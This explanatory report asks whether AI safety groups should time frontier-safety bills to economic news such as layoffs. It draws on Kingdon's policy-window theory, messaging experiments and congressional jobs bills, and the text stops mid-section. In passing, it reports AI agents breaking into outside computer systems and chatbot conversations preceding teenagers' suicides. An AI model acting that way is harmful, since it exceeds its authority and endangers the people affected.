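# Using Economic News to Time AI Safety Advocacy

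## What is the proposal, and what is a policy window?

Organizations that campaign for AI safety laws often have a draft that no legislator will sponsor this year. The draft might be a frontier safety law, which would require developers of the most capable AI models to test them for dangerous abilities, monitor their use, protect them from theft or hold back a model that fails a test. Without a sponsor, an organization can keep pressing its draft to try to change minds, or it can settle the details, line up allies and wait until politicians want to act. One proposal is that safety organizations have drafts ready and press them when economic news breaks, such as reports of layoffs, rising productivity or AI companies' revenue. The reasoning is that such news persuades legislators and voters more than any test of what an AI model can do.

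Political interest in AI safety has shifted enough to affect how advocates should divide their efforts. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, an adviser at the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, contrasts Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with its follow-up in Paris in early 2025. The Paris meeting was named the AI Action Summit, and US vice president JD Vance said there, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone sees three ways to work when interest is low. Advocates can argue harder for AI safety, design measures that also serve goals governments already have, or write blueprints for when interest returns. Whittlestone would have the field do all three at once, but concedes that a single organization could hardly manage it. Each group therefore has to decide how to divide a small staff between pushing for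 policy now and preparing for later.

### Economic signals and capability evaluations

An economic signal is published news of AI's effect on the economy. Revenue is what customers pay AI companies. Listed companies publish it every quarter, while figures for private ones come from press reports and the companies' own statements. Revenue shows how much buyers value the technology but is little guide to its effect on workers. News of layoffs comes from employers' announcements that name AI as a reason for cutting jobs, and from government employment statistics, which count lost jobs but don't record why they were lost. Productivity is output per hour of work, which statistical agencies estimate for whole economies and later revise.

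All of these are lagging indicators, which move only after the change they reflect has happened. A business has to buy an AI system, learn to use it and reorganize around it before AI can affect its payroll or output per hour. For each indicator, it is also hard to establish that AI and not something else caused the change. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026) points out that companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's part in job cuts.

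A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, including dangerous things such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers and outside testers can run one before a model's release. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht describes the people who use the results as developers deciding whether to deploy a model and policymakers who want to tie legal duties to levels of capability. This small audience needs training, because a score means little to someone who does not know what the tasks were or how far success on them carries over to other work. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating claims about AI* warns that companies test models on narrow tasks and then claim broad abilities, which misleads policymakers and the public. The dangers Leicht lists for evaluations include misreading and the normalization of inaction, where people get used to worrying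 results that nobody acts on.

| | When it appears | Main audience | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | After customers have paid | Investors, business press | Little for the headline, some accounting to compare companies |
| Layoffs | When employers announce or make cuts | Workers, voters, legislators | Nothing to grasp the harm, a good deal to establish its cause |
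| Productivity | After firms have reorganized; agencies revise it later | Economists, finance ministries | Statistics |
| Capability evaluation | Often before a model's release | Developers, government testers, specialists | How the test works and what it leaves out |

The proposal relies on economic signals, which come later than warnings from AI tests but which many more people can feel. This tradeoff looks best for layoffs. Productivity statistics are hardly easier for a legislator to interpret than a test score, and most people see revenue as good news for someone else. Economic signals also measure the size of AI's effects, which is a poor guide to danger. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would alarm its testers but would not affect employment figures.

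### Kingdon's three streams

The idea that a law has a better chance of passing at certain times comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on US health care and transportation policy for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon wanted to know why some subjects reach the top of the government's agenda while equally important ones never do. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces his answer to the "garbage can" model of 1972, in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision exist separately inside an organization and combine unpredictably. Kingdon likewise rejected the view that officials find a problem, then study the options, then choose the best one. He described three separate streams that run through government at the same time, each at its own speed.

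The problem stream consists of the conditions that people want government to fix. Legislators can attend seriously to only a few of the many conditions on that list. Cairney and Zahariadis stress in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016) that objective importance does not determine which ones get attention. Much depends on how advocates frame an issue and on what their audience already cares about. Political scientists use the term salience for how prominent an issue is in people's minds compared with other issues.

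Solutions develop in the policy stream, which Kingdon likened to a primeval soup. Researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest groups propose ideas, revise them and propose them again, a process Kingdon called softening. An idea survives if specialists think it would work and find it compatible with their values, if its cost looks tolerable, if the public could accept it and if elected officials might be receptive. A bill to create a large federal agency for testing AI models might fail because of its cost and return years later as a requirement that companies publish their own test results.

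The politics stream concerns whether policymakers are willing to act. It includes the national mood as politicians perceive it, pressure from interest groups, and which party holds office. Officials already in office sometimes change their minds, but Cairney and Zahariadis note that often only a change of government or a shift in the balance of Congress creates the motive to act.

A policy window is a short period in which all of these line up and a proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption. Someone still has to connect them, and Kingdon calls the people who do so policy entrepreneurs. They are politicians, officials or leaders of interest groups who spend years on a favored solution and attach it to whatever problem has just drawn attention. They need to have the solution ready beforehand because attention shifts between subjects far faster than anyone can work out a serious law.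 In Kingdon's words, advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand." When a major bill looks likely to pass Congress, many of them try to add their own provisions to it.

This is the theoretical basis for the prepared proposal, a policy drafted, costed and discussed with likely sponsors before there is demand for it. Cairney and Zahariadis also infer from the model that a problem may hold policymakers' attention only when they know a solution exists. If so, circulating a draft law helps keep a policy window open, and a group that withholds its draft until the right headline appears has misread the theory.

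Most windows close before anyone has used them. The Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, a guide for campaigners, summarizes Kingdon's reasons: the problem seems fixed, people decide that nothing will come of the effort, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single alternative emerges. Opponents can also delay action until the window closes. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference paper, describes how one side hurries to link its solution to the problem after a shock, while the other delays until alarm gives way to talk of costs. American gun policy shows how short a window can be. According to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter, support for stricter laws can jump by up to 20 percent after a mass shooting, but public interest generally fades within a month. Universal background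 checks have had more than 90 percent support and still not passed, because the politics stream never joined the problem and policy streams.

Kingdon's model is better at explaining laws that passed than at forecasting the next one. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report a long-standing complaint that researchers use the model's terms loosely and seldom measure its parts in the same way. Of the 334 journal articles they counted that applied the model between 2014 and 2022, about 27 percent concerned health and 5 percent economics. So there is little direct evidence on how economic statistics open policy windows, and an organization that plans around those statistics is extrapolating from other fields.

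### A worsening number or a sudden shock

Kingdon described two ways a problem can reach the agenda. An indicator such as the unemployment or crime rate can worsen until people claim that government must respond. Or a focusing event, a sudden and visible shock, can move a problem ahead of all other subjects. Kingdon thought that indicators alone often fail to make a problem evident and need "a little push" from an event.

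Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, to cover disasters, symbols that catch on and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who has studied the politics of disasters since the 1990s, narrowed the term. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland coauthored, repeats his stricter definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals possible harm, the harm falls on an identifiable place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill fits the whole definition, and it broke a long deadlock in Congress, which then passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also fit, but they seldom lead to new laws.

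By this definition, productivity is an indicator. It changes gradually, has no location and produces no victims that a news crew could film. Revenue is also an indicator, but an unusual one because a rise in it doesn't show harm. Its most likely political use is as a symbol. Kingdon's example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine because people already felt that costs were out of control. A startling revenue figure could become a similar symbol for a public that already suspects AI companies of getting rich at its expense, though Birkland would no longer count a symbol as a focusing event.

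Layoffs fall between indicators and events. The monthly employment figures are an indicator, but an announcement by a well-known company that it is replacing several thousand people with AI is much closer to an event. It has a date and a name, it hurts a particular community, and everyone hears of it at once. It may not be rare, though, because companies announce layoffs all the time, and a tenth announcement is less of a shock than the first. Repeated announcements could still open a policy window. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single events tended not to open windows, while accumulated experience of the same problem did.

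How quickly an indicator worsens also matters, which complicates the proposal. *Data Matters…Sometimes* (De Leo 2017) compares US policymaking on influenza and Ebola. In 2014, Ebola cases rose within months to more than fifteen times the total of all earlier outbreaks. The epidemic dominated the agenda, but officials were busy managing the emergency and advocates had no time to put together new laws. Avian influenza spread slowly through Southeast Asia from 2004 to 2007, which left time to develop solutions, build coalitions and find votes, and policy changed. But policymakers may ignore an indicator that worsens slowly, as they ignored the small Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s.

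If AI's effect on jobs follows the same pattern, a steep rise in unemployment would draw attention but crowd out legislation on anything except the emergency. A gradual rise would leave time to legislate, but legislators might not want to. Advocates of preparation can reply that a finished draft is what the Ebola case lacked. However, the comparison rests on a handful of outbreaks, and layoffs are harder to attribute to AI than illnesses are to a virus, because there is no equivalent of a laboratory test.

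The closest precedent may be COVID-19, which DeLeo and colleagues classed as a slow-onset, long-duration crisis. Experts had expected it, and it was not confined to one place. It filled the agendas of Congress and the press, but by early 2021 it had not yet led to thorough learning about how to prevent similar disasters. An economic change that unfolds over several years could likewise dominate politics without leading legislators to examine its cause.

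### Five premises

The case for timing AI safety advocacy by economic news consists of five separate claims.

1. **Economic signals persuade legislators and voters more than capability evaluations do.** This is false if people shrug at both, or if a vivid demonstration of a dangerous model moves them more than a jobs report.
2. **That persuasion opens policy windows.** People can worry about AI and their jobs for years without mobilization, that is, without signing petitions, protesting or changing their vote, and politicians can wait the worry out.
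3. **The windows admit frontier safety law.** Legislators who are alarmed about layoffs may vote for retraining or unemployment benefits and see no reason to regulate the testing of AI models.
4. **Groups with prepared proposals do better in those windows.** Officials may instead reach for drafts from their own departments, or from companies with more lobbyists.
5. **The windows open early enough to matter.** Economic signals lag, and a dangerous model could be in use before the figures move.

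The plan needs all five premises to be true, and any one can be false even if the other four are true. If the first premise has an 80 percent chance of being true, and each later one has an 80 percent chance given that those before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. At 90 percent each, it is about 59 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a plan can be more likely than not to fail even when each step is plausible.

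The fourth premise is worth acting on even if economic news turns out to have no political effect, because preparation could also help in a window opened by a cyberattack or an election. The other premises concern the narrower question of whether to hold effort back until the economic figures change. A mistake about the fifth would do the most harm, because a group that waits for a signal that comes too late cannot recover the lost time.

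### Who has argued for it

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, comes closest to the first two premises. Leicht's *AI & Jobs* argues that mainstream politicians can already understand job disruption because they remember what earlier waves of automation and trade did to places such as the Rust Belt, whereas loss of control over AI has no precedent they can picture. Both US parties might see an advantage in the subject. Democrats could tie lost jobs to the Republicans' friends in Silicon Valley, and Republicans could make them part of a populist program of protecting work. Leicht thought a policy window was opening but found no proposal ready for it. Universal basic income, shares of computing power and limits on automation all failed Leicht's test, which was whether a mainstream policymaker would feel good about introducing the idea as a bill tomorrow.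 These are all job policies, however. Leicht was not proposing to use the window for model testing, and has elsewhere argued against building a popular AI safety movement.

Andrew Hall, who launched the research lab Free Systems, distinguishes anxiety about AI from backlash, which Hall says includes concrete demands for punitive policies. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Hall's May 2026 essay for Free Systems, ties the arrival of backlash to a rise in unemployment of about two percentage points that the public blames on AI. Hall also makes a strong case for the fourth premise, arguing that politicians in a crisis take whatever ideas are most readily available, so someone has to draft good ones and test them in debate years ahead. These ideas, too, concern the economy, and include taxes designed not to punish productivity and profit-sharing that starts only if automation destroys jobs.

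Advocates who prepare for crises connect policy windows to AI safety law, but they mostly expect something other than economic news to open the window. Whittlestone describes an AI incident, either a stunning new capability or a conspicuous failure. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm hypothesizes that safety advocates would have more influence after an AI-related crisis if they had already given their proposals to trusted legislative staff. The crises gabsherm discusses are mainly cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

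Few people have combined these pieces into one plan, in which news about jobs and profits creates demand that a law about dangerous models then meets. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published by the AI developer Anthropic, presents one framework for governing advanced models and a separate one for workers and the economy, though it calls them two sides of the same challenge. A legislator whose district has just lost an employer could adopt the economic framework without reading the one on advanced models.

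## Does economic news move the public more than warnings of catastrophe?

Messages about lost jobs had more effect on people than messages about human extinction in an American and a British study that compared them. This gives some support to the plan's first premise, that economic signals persuade people more than capability evaluations do. But reading a short message about job losses is very different from hearing that a local insurer has laid off its claims department, and a warning of extinction is different from the result of a capability evaluation. In other experiments, which tested only job warnings, the added worry did little to change which laws people wanted and did not make them more willing to act.

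### Concern, policy preference, salience and mobilization

People can worry about AI without wanting a law, or want a law without ever thinking of it when they vote. Researchers therefore distinguish salience and mobilization from two weaker outcomes, concern (how worried people are about a harm) and policy preference (whether they favor a measure when asked).

Polls find widespread concern about AI and support for regulating it. In April 2026 the pollster Opinium surveyed the British public for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Euronews (2026) reported that seven in ten people were worried about the economic effects of job losses from AI, and more than half expected widespread unemployment. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 66 percent wanted close regulation of AI firms even if it slowed innovation,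 while 53 percent backed retraining guaranteed by the government. Regulation therefore drew more support than retraining even though the survey was about work. However, it is easy to agree with a pollster, and "close regulation" could describe very different policies.

Politicians have more reason to care about salience and mobilization than about opinion alone, because ignoring a weakly held opinion loses them few votes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues the public considers unimportant. Its aim is to identify which messages about AI would get people to act.

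### Job loss against extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. A message that people pick as most and least compelling equally often scores around zero.

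Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons scored modestly, and respondents more often picked those on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so a campaigner who chose that theme would depend less on exact wording.

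Two of the paper's four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, and the paper argues for mobilizing the public to demand regulation. Their advocacy doesn't explain the poor score for existential risk, since they take that risk seriously and would presumably have liked the message to work. The small number of messages is a bigger weakness. Each theme had only three, so it is hard to tell how much of a score is due to the subject and how much to the writing. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, did so badly that it dragged down the score for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been about zero.

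The method also has no control group, so it shows which message people prefer but not whether even the top-ranked one would lead anyone to act who otherwise would not have.

In a British trial, by contrast, people were most willing to act after reading about environmental damage from AI. The Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, ran the trial on 3,467 adults in March 2026. According to the LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, it was randomized and preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plan beforehand. On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

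These scores are secondhand, and the post gives no units for them. If the lab set its top result at 100 and scaled the others to match, job loss could trail environmental damage by a lot or a little. The post is also not always reliable on other people's figures. According to the post, the Seismic Foundation found that concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues, drawing on the foundation's survey and others, describe it as steady at around 60 percent.

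More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. That total combines participants who read about different harms, so it doesn't show that reading about jobs produced more signatures than reading about extinction. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's funding request on Manifund, describes a plan for eight experimental conditions. If the trial used eight, each group had about 430 people. At a signature rate of 25 percent, the margin of error on a comparison between two groups would be nearly six percentage points either way, which is enough to hide a difference that campaigners would care about.

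Both rankings put jobs well above extinction. They have different winners partly because the Seismic test didn't include an environmental theme. If the British result is right, a group that wants the most mobilizing subject should talk about power stations and water supplies, with layoffs as its second or third choice.

Warnings of extinction may also do badly for reasons other than their being about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to things they cannot connect with their own lives. A message about jobs differs from one about extinction in all of these ways. In the study behind *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a hypothetical story about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI was the most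 compelling, ahead of real stories from news reports. A dangerous capability can evidently hold people's attention when the story is about one person, so the low scores for extinction are weak evidence that the public will ignore evaluations of weapons risk.

### What job warnings change

Political scientists Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested whether people become more alarmed when job losses seem close. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth received no timeline. All participants then estimated when automation would reach their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry and gave their views on several policies.

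Forecasts with an early date did not worry people more than those with a late one, and they did not raise support for universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the groups that read any of the three forecasts, they found more concern about unemployment but no change in policy preferences, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Individually, only the forecast for 2060 significantly increased worry. The researchers suggest that readers found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

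If disbelief was the obstacle, real layoffs might succeed where forecasts failed, because nobody needs to trust an expert to believe that a company has cut its staff. A supporter of the plan could fairly say that Menon and Zhang tested warnings about the future, which the plan would replace with economic news. But the null result on policy is harder to dismiss, because the forecasts together made people more concerned without increasing their support for any of the policies.

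*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, run between October 10 and November 4, 2024. Participants read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation. The balanced one combined both. All participants then said whether politicians should intervene, gave arguments for their answer, chose from nine policies and said whether they would sign a petition on Change.org.

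Of those who read no statement, 64 percent already wanted politicians to intervene and 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The statements changed people's answers by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses in their arguments | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |
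| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

An increase of 6.7 points from three paragraphs of text is a respectable effect, and it shows that a message about jobs can make people want government to act. But the message did not steer them toward any particular policy. Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly and by similar amounts after all three statements, including the optimistic one, so reading about AI at all seems to have mattered more for these policies than reading bad news about it. The regulation category covered stronger rules on AI and social media and the breakup of big technology companies, so support for it is weak evidence of demand for testing dangerous models.

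The effect also faded. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no differences between the groups in demand for intervention or support for any policy. Much had happened in between, including a US presidential election and the fall of the German government. Still, an organization hoping to use bad economic news should expect its effect to be brief unless the news keeps coming.

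The participants seem to have been thinking about the economy rather than themselves, since none of the statements significantly changed how likely they thought they were to lose their own jobs. Battiston and colleagues describe a more personal experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025) that had a different result. Workers watched videos of language models doing the task they did most often in their own jobs. The videos affected their support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

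The Anelli experiment fits poorly with the plan's first premise. A video of a model doing someone's work is much more like a capability evaluation than a jobs report, because it shows what the technology can do before it has affected the labor market. Yet the video affected views on regulation, while Menon and Zhang's forecasts of lost jobs did not. Perhaps ordinary people can respond to capability results if they understand the capability and have reason to fear it.

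### Few people who say they will act do so

Battiston and colleagues also found that most people who said they would sign a petition did not. Almost 43 percent of participants said they would sign one of three petitions, but about 3 percent did, or one in every 14 of those who had said they would. Some of this gap arose because the polling company did not allow a link to Change.org until the end of the survey, after people had answered a great many questions. The three-country survey also sent people to another website, which may partly explain why its signature rate was so far below the British trial's.

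The pessimistic statement had no significant effect even on the intention to sign. Judging by the precision of the other estimates, the experiment would probably have missed a change of less than 2.5 points, so a small benefit remains possible. The claim in the paper's subtitle that politicizing AI reduces mobilization potential fits the results for the optimistic and balanced statements, but not the pessimistic one. The experiment suggests that an advocate's message about lost jobs will lead more people to agree that something must be done, but that about as many as before will offer to do it.

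The researchers could not match signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether the pessimistic group signed more often. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one.

The gap between intention and action weakens the Seismic ranking, because Trippenbach and colleagues asked people to judge messages and did not observe what they did afterward. Participants in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected a threat to their own employment with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. So jobs may be the subject people find most compelling and still be one they deal with privately, by taking a course or trying not to draw attention at work.

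Researchers can measure action more strictly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of chatbot persuasion, counted petition signatures and donations from participants' own bonuses. It also gave people a dull clicking task that raised £0.03 a click for a campaign, up to £3. Clicking a hundred times for a cause shows more commitment than ticking a box, and the experiments on job warnings have used no comparable measure.

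Outside experiments, the public has already mobilized over AI several times, though not because of economic statistics. According to the LessWrong post, more than 800 community groups in 49 US states are campaigning against data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. One petition in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a project. In February 2026, PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, held its largest protest to date in London, and about 300 people came. The results clearly differ, though the numbers are not directly comparable because signing a petition takes less effort than marching.

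Opponents of data centers talk about water, electricity bills and noise. Those are economic grievances of a kind, but they are responses to nearby construction, not to jobs reports. Some of the opposition may have little to do with AI. Free Systems cites an argument by the journalist Matthew Yglesias that the opposition is mostly the usual resistance to building near people's homes.

Other bursts of public reaction followed news that wasn't economic. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through summits and open letters about extinction, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had died by suicide after conversations with chatbots. Euronews reports that a proposed boycott called QuitGPT surged in popularity after OpenAI signed a deal with the US Department of War in February 2026. People who search for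 a topic don't necessarily become activists, and these are single episodes without a comparison group. But they suggest that an organization watching only economic figures would have missed much of what has so far roused people about AI.

The British trial offers one possible reason. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people were also more willing to act on present harms and on harms to people they felt responsible for. On that account, news that a profitable company is replacing its staff might move people to act because it gives them somebody to be angry with, while news of a rise in output per hour would not. But the correlation doesn't establish that making people angry would lead them to act, since people who are already inclined to act may be angrier.

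### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

Most people still put AI well below other issues. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems in importance. Yet 57 percent were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships.

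AI's rank among Americans' concerns had changed only a little by spring 2026. A survey by the polling firm Blue Rose found that, as of January, AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue but was still outside the top 20. In April, Fox News asked Americans to name the most important issue in their own words. Free Systems calculates that at most 1 percent said AI, because those answers would have gone into the "other" category, which held only 1 percent of all answers. The question recorded only each person's top issue, so AI could still have been many voters' fifth or sixth concern.

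Voters in the November 2026 midterms were most concerned with economics, according to NBC's exit polls (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that big majorities in CBS's own exit polls also opposed building data centers in their communities. But voters can firmly oppose a data center and still choose a candidate for other reasons.

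Three weeks after the election, Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours still described salience as what was missing. Wiblin (2026) writes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that it is not yet extremely important to them. Wiblin wants the public to do more about AI and has every reason to hope that salience is higher, so his admission deserves some weight.

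These polls could support the case for using economic news. Voters already care about the economy, so a campaign that connects AI to wages and jobs doesn't have to persuade them to care about something new. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that most people see AI as one of several pressures that make life less secure, and that campaigners should start from that view.

Voters who are angry about the economy can blame prices, taxes or the party in power instead of AI. Borwein and colleagues (2024), as summarized by Battiston and colleagues, found that candidates who promise to protect workers gain fewer votes when the threat is automation and AI than when it is offshoring. This may be because a foreign factory is easier to blame than software. Battiston and colleagues add that parties cannot yet tell who the long-term winners and losers will be.

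### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

An organization could talk about both jobs and catastrophe instead of choosing between them. Some critics of the AI safety movement say this is a mistake, because talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim on 10,800 people. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split evenly between the United States and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group read nothing.

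Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and 0.25 in June. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. The drop did not reappear in June, when the estimated effect was an increase of 0.11 points.

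Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated both kinds of harm about equally for how much each would matter if it happened. Warnings of catastrophe do persuade people a little, and they don't appear to make people worry less about immediate harms. So an organization can publish an alarming evaluation in the same month as an alarming jobs report without much fear that one will cancel the other's effect.

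Hoes and Gilardi's main results concern people's beliefs about risks. Their surveys also asked about a petition for responsible AI development, but the article itself reports no results for those questions. They also did not examine crowding out in the opposite direction, which matters more to this plan. News of layoffs might leave people with less attention for weapons or loss of control, and a campaign that used jobs to attract an audience could find that the audience only wanted to hear about jobs.

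### Forecasts and messages are not layoffs

All these experiments replaced an economic signal with something easier to put in a survey. Menon and Zhang used a forecast, Battiston and colleagues a politician's speech, and Trippenbach and colleagues a set of slogans. A real layoff could have a stronger effect than these substitutes because people hear about it repeatedly, some of them know the workers, and it has already happened. But Battiston and colleagues made participants answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing, so participants paid it closer attention than most people pay to the news.

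Research on elections suggests that actual economic harm also influences voters it doesn't directly affect. According to Free Systems, the economist George Stigler observed in 1973 that economic fluctuations shift more votes than the number of people directly affected can explain. Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg later proposed that voters judge the economy by what happens to people like themselves, including neighbors and friends. By recent estimates, a one-point rise in the unemployment rate lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one percentage point. No experiment testing messages about AI has measured a change in votes.

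These estimates come from ordinary downturns, in which output and employment fall together. Voters punished whoever was in office and didn't have to decide whether a new technology was responsible. AI safety advocates would need a more specific response, in which voters blame AI and then favor a law about it. Election studies can't show whether that would happen, and the closest experiments are not encouraging, because they found weak effects on support for particular policies.

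The plan's central comparison, between economic news and warnings of catastrophe, remains largely untested. To test it properly, researchers would show one group a report of real layoffs at a named company and another group a real evaluation result, such as a model's success at helping with a cyberattack. Both reports would need to be equally vivid and believable, and a third group would read about an unrelated topic. The researchers would measure all four outcomes, then measure them again some weeks later to see how much of any effect remained.

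Such an experiment would need many participants if it measured real action. If 3 percent of people signed, as in the three-country study, detecting a rise to 4 percent with 80 percent probability would take about 5,300 people in each group. The largest group Battiston and colleagues had was 3,304. A cheaper alternative would be to survey people in towns before and after a large employer announced cuts it attributed to AI, and to compare them with people in similar towns. However, towns that lose a large employer differ from others in ways besides their exposure to AI.

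There is even less evidence for the other two economic signals. The closest thing to a test of productivity news is Battiston and colleagues' optimistic statement, which promised higher productivity and new jobs. People who read it became less likely to want government to intervene and less willing to sign a petition. Good productivity figures might therefore calm voters unless they come with news of lost jobs, and a record quarter for an AI company could have the same effect.

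## What has moved legislators?

Members of Congress responded to news about AI and jobs with bills about jobs. None of the main ones would require a developer to test, monitor, secure or hold back a dangerous model. In August and September 2026, legislators instead faced news that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside computer systems, and that laboratory staff were publicly warning of catastrophe. By September 10, the Senate majority leader was working on a frontier safety bill. But by early December, Congress had passed neither a frontier safety law nor any of the jobs bills. These events are therefore better evidence of what prompts legislators to draft bills than of what gets bills passed.

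### Bills to count lost jobs and retrain workers

Between March 15, 2025 and March 15, 2026, members of Congress introduced six bills that explicitly aimed to measure AI's effect on work or to help workers cope with it. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI policy research organization GovAI, identifies better data and more training as the bills' two main priorities.

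The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Mark Warner, would make companies and federal agencies report how AI is affecting their workforces. Warner and Republican senator Mike Rounds also proposed a commission of industry experts, academics and legislators to look for "practical solutions," according to GovCIO Media's *Lawmakers Eye Coordinated Strategy for AI Workforce Development*. GovAI calls concern about AI and work bipartisan, but not all of the bills have sponsors from both parties. FedScoop reported that three Senate Democrats had introduced the Workforce of the Future Act, which would spend tens of millions of dollars on training grants.

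Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that the AI Workforce PREPARE Act would add questions about AI to federal surveys, let the Labor Department hire AI specialists and set up a research hub, and encourage companies to share data on their AI use. Employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. The bill's main backers, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat John Hickenlooper, are the senior members of a Senate subcommittee on employment, which held a hearing on July 29, 2026.

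The hearing gave little help to anyone hoping to alarm Congress with economic news. The witnesses wanted better data, but they largely played down the risk of mass unemployment. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, told senators that early evidence didn't yet show broad job losses from AI. Palagashvili added that hiring of young people in fields exposed to AI might have begun to slow before the major generative models came out.

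Both predictions and actual layoffs prompted these bills. Several appeared in one week of December 2025. As background, Nextgov's *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace 6 to 7 percent of the US workforce and a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Built In also mentions mass layoffs at Amazon, Meta and Google, which had made people more worried. Amodei's warning was about employment, but it came from an AI lab and concerned what AI would soon be able to do, so the jobs bills were not purely a response to published economic figures.

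### Taxes on AI companies and larger unemployment benefits

In the summer of 2026, some legislators moved from studying the problem to proposing ways to fund a response. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales pay a one-time tax in stock. The government would then own half of each company and pay dividends to taxpayers.

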